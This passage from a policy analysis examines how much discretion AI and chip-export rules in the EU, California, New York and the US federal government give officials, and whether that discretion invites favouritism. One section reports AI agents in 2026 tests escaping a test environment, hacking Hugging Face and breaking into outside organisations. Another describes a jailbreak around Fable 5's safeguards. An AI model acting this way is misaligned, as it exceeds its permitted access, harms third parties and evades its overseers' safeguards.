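The Gujarat and California studies compared discretion with rules that ignored useful information. A lottery selects plants regardless of how much they pollute, and a uniform penalty is the same however much harm a discharge does. A published rule that sent inspectors to the plants with the worst recent readings would have been a harder test for discretion. In Hungary, by contrast, auctions brought in information through competing bids, and discretion let officials avoid holding an auction.

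Officials' motives matter at least as much. The Punjabi officers used their freedom to find better prices, while the Hungarian results suggest that some officials used theirs to help connected firms. A country's wealth does not reliably predict which will happen. Bandiera and colleagues cite cross-country research by Bosio and others, which found that laws restricting procurement help in most low-income countries but do harm in richer ones. Yet relaxing the controls helped in Punjab, because the people applying them were often the larger problem.

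The Punjabi officers also knew that somebody could check their work. All four groups entered their purchases in an online system, researchers visited offices at random to verify the goods, and cash purchases were still subject to an audit after the year ended. The experiment therefore supports giving officials freedom when others can measure what they do with it, but it provides little evidence about freedom without such a record.

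### How much carries over to AI

The Gujarat result has limited relevance to frontier AI, which has few developers. Gujarat's regulator had to choose among hundreds of plants because it could not visit them all. A government with enough staff could examine every frontier model, so it would not need discretion over whom to inspect. That discretion is easier to defend for chip exports, where officials may have to choose which of many shipments to inspect closely.

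The Californian result applies better to AI, because it concerns how officials respond to a violation once they know about it. But the water boards had thousands of past violations to learn from. An AI official may face only a few serious cases in a career, each involving a different kind of model, and so has less chance to develop the expertise that makes discretion valuable.

The researchers in Punjab could tell whether an officer had done well by comparing what different offices paid for the same item, such as a pen. AI safety has no comparable measure. If an official approves a model and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been safe, or the company may have been lucky. An audit after the fact is therefore a weaker check on AI officials than on procurement officers, at least until an accident happens. Bandiera and colleagues also note that the closed checklist limited auditors' ability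 to respond to new loopholes. An AI reviewer with a fixed list might likewise be unable to ask about a danger that nobody had foreseen.

A regulator can perform well on average and still allow serious harm. The regulator in the invented example missed two dirty plants out of ten and still did much better than a lottery. If an AI regulator examined five developers properly but protected a sixth, the sixth might account for most of the risk.

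Small numbers would also make favouritism hard to prove. Suppose three of six developers donate to the governing party, and officials treat exactly those three leniently. Even this match would occur by chance one time in 20. The Punjab experiment, with hundreds of officers and thousands of purchases, could not reliably detect a 3 percent change in prices.

Governments could test how officials use their discretion by assigning applications to reviewers at random, or by having two teams judge the same application without knowing which company submitted it. Chip export licences would probably suit these tests better than model releases, because there are more of them and a mistaken delay is easier to reverse. Governments are unlikely to let researchers decide at random which dangerous models reach the market.

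## How much discretion AI laws in Europe, California and New York leave

The European Union, California and New York have all adopted laws that place special duties on developers of the most capable AI models. The text of these laws can show whether officials have room to trade leniency for political favour, but not whether any official has done so.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
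|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents | Largely as in California |
| Trigger | More than 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision | More than 10^26 training operations and, for the main duties, over $500 million in annual revenue | Largely as in California |
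| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall of the model | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Safe harbour | None until a European standard exists; a voluntary code makes compliance easier to show | None, except for reasonable statements made in good faith | No general one |
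| Route to court | The company appeals after the Commission decides | The attorney general must sue | The attorney general must sue |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The duty to mitigate systemic risks

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could do harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or single arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not belong in this group. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, so officials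 have discretion even where the Act sets a precise number.

Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to test their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these four duties. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which copies the amended text, words them exactly as before. The Omnibus mainly helped other companies. It moved the deadlines for many "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

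A careful developer would struggle to know whether it had met the duty to mitigate. Suppose its model completes 40 percent of a set of simulated break-ins, and new safeguards cut this to 4 percent. The developer has mitigated the risk in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Act sets no acceptable level, so an official could object that 4 percent of a million attempts is still 40,000 break-ins. The duty also covers "possible" risks, including foreseeable harm to "society as a whole". The developer cannot prove that it overlooked none of these, even if it documents every risk it looked for.

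The other duties vary in how much discretion they leave. An official can check whether a developer ran adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and kept records of them. But the duty to have "adequate" cybersecurity is about as vague as the duty to "mitigate".

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, so a developer that made a reasonable misjudgement has a defence. Article 93 gives developers less protection. It lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", and a company that refuses risks a fine. The Commission needs "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation before it can demand that a company mitigate a systemic risk, but the clause on recalls, the harshest measure, contains no such test. EU law requires every measure to be proportionate,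 which would give a company grounds to challenge a recall, but it might lose months of sales before a court ruled.

### What a company gains by signing the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, supplies some of the missing detail. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. It also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But signatories still write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

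Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the Commission will focus on whether companies that sign the Code follow it, and may treat their commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. Signatories will also "benefit from increased trust". Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. PYMNTS reported that Meta chose not to sign.

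The Commission also promised leniency to signatories for the Code's first year, until August 2026. If they had not yet carried out every commitment, it would assume good faith and would not treat them as having broken the Code.

Signing the Code is a poor example of a favour, though a company might do it partly to please the Commission. The Code requires real safety work, and every developer can join on the same terms. In Pritchett's language, it is closer to an open deal than a closed one. The Commission also gives a sensible reason for questioning other companies more: it knows less about what they do. "Trust" is harder to defend because no outsider can measure it. It would be a bad sign if a company outside the Code supplied equally good evidence and still faced many more demands.

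The Code is also weaker than a safe harbour, because a company that follows it can still be found to have broken the Act. Only compliance with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. In the worked example, the Code lowers m, the cost of gaining protection through safety work, but v may stay well above zero.

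Verification is another weak point. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups and researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on what developers report about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about computing power and test results. An official who cannot check a claim has to decide whether to believe it, and a company's standing with the Commission could affect that decision.

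### How the Commission chooses its cases

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets the procedure for fines. The Commission "may" open proceedings, and the regulation lists no criteria for choosing among companies. The Commission must issue a formal decision to close a case, but it doesn't have to explain why it never opened one. A company that builds products on someone else's model can file a complaint. If that complaint leads to a case, the Commission must hear the company before closing it, which gives at least one outsider a way to object to leniency.

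The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it formally opens a case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This power may matter more to a developer than the fine, because a competitor could release a similar model in the meantime.

Developers have real procedural rights if the Commission proposes a fine. They get at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages, and can see every document that the preliminary findings mention. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, had asked for stronger rights of defence in the draft.

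The Commission can also leave a suspected breach unpunished for years without losing the right to fine the company. It has five years to impose a fine, but a request for information restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. EU competition law has similar limits, so they are not evidence of hostility towards AI developers. But a company has a reason to stay on good terms with the Commission for as long as its case is open.

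Much of the supervision happens in private. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice". Their stated purpose is to clarify what the law requires and improve safety practices, which is reasonable when the duties are new. Limited staffing is another innocent reason for informality. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began. But because the dialogues are private, outsiders cannot compare what the Commission accepted from one developer with what it demanded from another.

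The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Until that month, supervision had been "very cooperative", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers.

The first cases are likely to concern OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously made this threat in connection with specific incidents. Both companies had voluntarily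 handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission has since asked how many incidents occurred, whether they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had opened no formal case against either company. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that it might open one in December or January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model's release, while Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development". Only the Court of Justice can settle this conflict, and until it does, the Commission can choose whether to pursue the companies on a contested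 reading of the Act.

Both companies had signed the Code but still faced scrutiny. This is only slight evidence against the claim of favouritism, because the incidents were public and had outside victims, so any regulator would have found it awkward to stay silent.

The EU regime largely meets the first three conditions. A developer often cannot show that it has met the duty to mitigate, the Commission chooses whom to pursue, and the penalties are large, with a maximum fine of €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. If the penalty in the worked example is raised from 500 to 600, the best amount to spend on favour rises from 22 to about 24. This assumes that favour works as well on the Commission as it does in the example, which nothing in the public record of these inquiries shows.

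### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, the state's present law, which is less vague. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two.

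California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The statute defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer that doesn't follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

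This removes some of the vagueness, because the company decides which tests are good enough and publishes its decision, so the state does not have to. If a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release, the attorney general only has to check whether the laboratory did so. The company can also tell in advance whether it is complying, which it cannot do under a "reasonable care" standard.

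But the company also decides how precise its promises are. Suppose one developer promises to run 40 named tests and finish them two weeks before release, while another promises "appropriate testing". The first breaks its framework if it runs only 39 tests, while the second could run five and still be hard to prosecute. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, and an attorney general who wanted a target would find one most easily among the companies that had promised the most. A company can also revise its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

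In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, but it replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous. The legislature had avoided vagueness in the duty itself, but what the duty required of OpenAI depended on a vague document that OpenAI had written.

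New York followed a similar path. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which enacted them in 2026. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most duties into line with California's. But developers in New York must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

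The amendments also created an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and issue rules, which could clarify developers' duties or add vague new ones. The governor controls the department, but the attorney general is elected separately, so a company seeking leniency might need the goodwill of both.

The state laws largely fail to meet the third condition. California's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single violation costs such a company less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. If the penalty in the worked example is $1 million, the expected loss is $180,000 and the firm spends nothing on political favour. It would need to face about 56 such violations for favour to be worthwhile. The attorney general also has to persuade a court before the company pays anything, whereas the EU can act first and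 defend its decision later.

An attorney general can threaten more than a fine. California's attorney general also supervises charities, and so had a say when OpenAI, which is controlled by a non-profit, reorganised its business in 2025. Attorney General Rob Bonta decided not to oppose the plan after obtaining concessions. Most concerned safety and the charity's assets, which were proper subjects for the review. But Bonta also announced a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California, which has much less to do with protecting a charity. This happened before SB 53 took effect and doesn't show that OpenAI escaped a penalty, but it does show that an official with power over one matter can obtain concessions on another.

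Under California's *SB 53*, nobody outside the government will be able to check whether two companies with similar incidents received similar treatment. The law exempts incident reports, risk assessments and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, according to ZwillGen, the state must publish annual figures on safety incidents, but in anonymous and combined form. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a detailed report might teach an attacker how to misuse a model.

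### Political pressure on enforcement

The Commission enforces the AI Act and also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies affected by the Act's strictest duties are based. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. That November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to looser digital rules. The Commission replied that its rules treated all companies alike and that the EU had a sovereign right to make them.

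The best evidence that such pressure has affected enforcement comes from competition law. In September 2025 news agencies reported that the Commission had held back a fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected, while the EU waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. Days later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. If the reports were right, trade policy delayed the fine but did not prevent it.

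This pressure is less direct than a company's favours to its own regulator. An American developer could please officials in Washington, who could then press the European Commission on its behalf. The Commission might then treat the developer more gently, even if flattery from companies had no effect on it.

The Digital Omnibus is weaker evidence of political favour than its timing suggests. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, when American pressure was strong, but explained the delays by the need to simplify the rules and the late arrival of technical standards. European companies also benefited, which suggests ordinary lobbying more than a favour to one firm. The changes left intact the duties on frontier models, most of which come from American companies. If Washington had dictated the changes, they would probably have weakened those duties.

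State enforcement also faces federal pressure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. That word is vague enough to give federal officials the same kind of discretion in judging state laws as state officials have in enforcing those laws against companies.

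Older and broader laws give state officials more discretion than the new AI statutes do. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about an online test whose author had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Bailey complained that three chatbots had put Trump last and one had refused to answer. He suggested that the companies might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law, which bans deceptive business practices, and demanded internal records on how they shaped their chatbots' answers. He said he was acting because Missourians deserved the truth, not "AI-generated propaganda".

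The inquiry had a possible legal basis, because a company that advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly rigging its answers might well deceive its customers. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so no developer could prove that its chatbot had given the right one. The choice of companies also matched how their chatbots had answered. According to press reports, the chatbots from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had put Trump first, and neither company received a letter. Microsoft received one, although its chatbot was reportedly the one that had refused to rank anyone.

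The Missouri inquiry comes closer to the pattern in crony systems than anything in the three AI laws. The companies could not show that they complied, the attorney general chose which of them to question, and a more flattering answer about the president was an obvious way to avoid trouble. The penalty was less clear. Missouri's law allows up to $1,000 per violation, which could add up for a product with millions of users, but the companies had a strong constitutional free speech defence. Bailey's letters only demanded information, and they do not show that any company changed its chatbot or that he would have dropped the matter if one had.

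A month later, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned roughly a dozen AI companies that they would use their powers against chatbots that harmed children. These officials also rely on broad consumer laws, but they sent competing companies the same warning, and no company could satisfy them by having its chatbot praise a politician.

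## US control of AI models and chips in 2025 and 2026

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety duties for frontier models. Yet in June 2026 the government forced one leading developer to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to hold back a launch. It relied on an executive order, three private letters, and calls and meetings that outsiders know about mainly from the companies or unnamed officials.

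The evidence is uneven. The order is public, reporters saw two of the three letters, and lawyers have described the legal grounds for the third. The companies' public statements are self-interested, and accounts of who told whom what come mostly from anonymous sources.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and a voluntary framework for developers. After testing, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can ask for that decision, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help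 officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

With early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, a bank or an electricity company could repair its systems before criminals had the same tool. But the order does not define a trusted partner or give criteria for choosing one. It also does not define "covered frontier model", a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out to lawmakers.

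Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although many press reports described them as a wait before public release. It also points out that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may then have the model to themselves. If a developer submitted a model on 1 March, its partners could have it by 31 March, but the order would not require public release by any date.

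The framework section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, treats this clause as the result of a dispute. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access, and technology leaders reportedly stopped a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. They worried, among other things, that a voluntary review would turn into a licence.

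The disclaimer applies only to its own section. Another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and a third gives nobody a right to sue under the order. Officials could therefore comply with the disclaimer and still use export law to stop a release.

Tillipman describes a quieter form of pressure from the government's role as a customer. An agency buying AI services can score a bidder higher if its model has been through the review, without requiring a licence. She compares this with FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud computing, which began as guidance to agencies and became a practical requirement for selling to them before Congress wrote it into law. Days after the order, a presidential memorandum directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with its AI policies.

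Tillipman also objects to letting the NSA make the decisive judgment. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office, had already completed more than 40 assessments under publicly announced agreements with developers. She accepts that the test questions must stay secret, but sees no such reason to hide the standard itself or deny developers a way to challenge a decision.

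### The letters to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two models with the same underlying abilities. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group. At 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs an export licence.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

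*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets Commerce require a licence for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

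Is-informed letters are common in the chip trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually concern sales to particular foreign buyers, and that a public restriction often follows. Lawyers called the reach of this one unprecedented, for several reasons:

- Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology. Its only previous attempt, a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration declined to enforce, covered just the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.
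- It treated use of the model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had told companies that remote use of software was not one, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power.
- It required a licence for every foreigner in every country, although the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a French nurse summarise a medical article.

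Mayer Brown nonetheless accepts that public reports about the models' offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing a risk.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the government's version, mostly from unnamed officials. In that account, experts at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards, that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. It also says that five other companies had found a workaround and that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

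Anthropic played down the jailbreak in its public statement. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Both accounts could be partly true. A demonstration may reveal only trivial flaws and still worry an official who cannot tell what a skilled attacker could do with the same technique.

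The government's best on-the-record account came a month later from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls. He told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026), and confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Commerce does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter.

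Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to its own foreign employees, but Fable stayed blocked. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

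On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique. According to the Miami Herald, the filter stopped the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and CAISI tested the filter before the controls ended. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the government had said four weeks earlier that it did not require preclearance.

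The final letter was conditional on three commitments from Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which cites a copy seen by Reuters. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

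The first two commitments are ordinary safety measures. The third is vague, because Anthropic cannot tell in advance how much cooperation is enough. The company did not know before 12 June that Commerce would use export law in this way, but after 30 June it knew that Commerce could do so again and might cite a broken commitment as the reason.

### OpenAI's restricted launch

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said publicly that it had shown the government the model's capabilities and was limiting the launch "at their request" (The National, 2026). The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy made the request. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict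 a model before its release.

Other details come from a leaked memo by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Decoder reported that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The first group had 20 members (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but objected to making such a process permanent (Fortune, 2026).

The public launch followed on 9 July, after OpenAI had received what it called a green light from the government. Fortune (2026) reported that day that Altman had indicated the company made many changes during the talks, but that he had not listed them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the changes were safety improvements.

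It is unclear how voluntarily OpenAI agreed to a staggered launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Kessler gave better evidence for this than any of the critics. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". But OpenAI had promised to follow the executive order within days of its signing, before Anthropic received any letter, so it might have agreed anyway.

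The two cases offer the nearest thing to a comparison between similar firms:

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Method | Export control letter | Request from two White House offices |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody outside the company | About 20 approved partners |
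| Time without general access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Known changes | A filter against the reported jailbreak | Not disclosed |

Anthropic had quarrelled publicly with the administration, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. OpenAI had better relations with the administration but was still delayed by nearly two weeks, so those relations did not spare it from control. It did get gentler treatment, since it received a request instead of a legal ban and kept some customers. That difference could be due to the circumstances. Fable was already in public use and had a reported hole in its safeguards, so officials could not simply ask for a delay.

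Anthropic's remark about GPT-5.5 suggests a closer comparison. If that model could find the same flaws and the government took no action against it, officials applied their standard to only one company. But they may have worried less about the flaws in the demonstration than about what else the jailbreak could unlock in a stronger model. Settling the question would require a case in which a developer on good terms with the White House released an equally capable model with an equally serious vulnerability to jailbreaks.

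### A review framework that only companies have seen

On 4 August, officials showed the finished or nearly finished framework to about a dozen companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. The administration had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

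Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefing or spoke to those who did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which they must hold it in a secure environment and limit their own employees' access.

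The framework appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers therefore avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer rivals whose models look government-approved. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that worry US officials most.

The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary jointly lead the review, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI dealt with more than one official in June. It had already told senior officials about its limited launch when Lutnick telephoned Altman, according to The Decoder. Nothing suggests that the three leaders of the review made separate demands for favours, as the uncoordinated agencies do in Shleifer and Vishny's model, but a developer would have reason to stay on good terms with all of them.

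The White House took a more public step at the end of September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Without a penalty to waive, officials can't favour a company through lenient enforcement. But an official could later cite a broken commitment as a reason to use export controls, as Lutnick's final letter to Anthropic allows for that company's commitments.

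Trusted-partner status lets officials reward companies as well as threaten them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A security company that got access to a model a few weeks early could find flaws in its clients' systems before any competitor had the same tool. Firms that build no AI therefore have a reason to please officials, and they far outnumber frontier developers.

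The article on the chokepoint state reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" to be well placed for selection. The article interprets this as a patronage relationship, but any lawyer would give similar advice about a government programme without published criteria, and a company might follow it by showing that its security is good. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give the Republican Party early access before an election and refuse the Democrats. It has no evidence that officials have done this. It argues that they could do so secretly, which is true as long as the list and the criteria stay private.

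### Chips and the price of permission

Commerce controls chip exports under the same 2018 statute, and it had used private notices for chips first. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling its H20 chip in China required a licence. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within precise, published performance limits, but it still lost the sales and took a charge of $4.5 billion. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308 chip.

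The government began granting licences that summer, after Jensen Huang met the president. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China. He told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had negotiated a lower share.

The legal basis for the payments was doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Defenders could argue that the companies had volunteered the money, and that a chip made in Taiwan is not an export from an American state. The companies had the best standing to test these arguments in court, but they had little reason to sue because they had just obtained the licences they wanted.

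The US government's expected share of Nvidia's H20 sales to China was slow to arrive. In late August 2025 Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more of the revenue, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it and the company had shipped nothing under the new licences. H20 sales in the following quarter were about $50 million, so a 15 percent share would have been at most about $7.5 million. The Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

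In December Trump extended the idea to the H200, a far more powerful chip, at a rate of 25 percent. This time the administration published the terms. A Commerce rule of January 2026 set conditions for considering licence applications, including testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a limit on shipments of a chip to China of half those to American customers. A presidential proclamation then imposed a 25 percent import tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the country and go on to foreign buyers. Since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they must pass through the United States for testing, the government can collect its share as an import tariff, which is neither a licence fee nor an export tax, at least in form.

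By late February 2026 Nvidia had still earned no revenue from H200 sales to China. The US government had approved small quantities, but the company did not know whether Beijing would let them in. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308 chips in China in the last quarter of 2025. A 15 percent share would be about $58 million, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said the company was ready to pay. If the government collected any substantial sum in these first months, it probably came from AMD.

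The August 2025 payment fits the definition of a favour better than anything in the record on models. No rule required it, and one statute seemed to forbid it. It also did nothing to address the security concern that justified the licence, because a chip is just as useful to a Chinese military laboratory after the seller has given up 15 percent of the price. But the money was meant for the Treasury, not any official, and two competitors got the same rate, so in Pritchett's terms the payment was closer to an open deal than a closed one. The tariff of January 2026, which turned this private bargain into something like an ordinary tax, is more open still because it applies to any company whose chips meet the description.

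The government used its published chip controls less over the same period. As of July 2026, the Commerce Department had added no company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited by S&P Global. Meanwhile, its export control bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The trade truce with China is a likely reason for the gap, but the gap still shows how much the use of a legal power can change without any change in the statute.

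### The government's case and the critics' case

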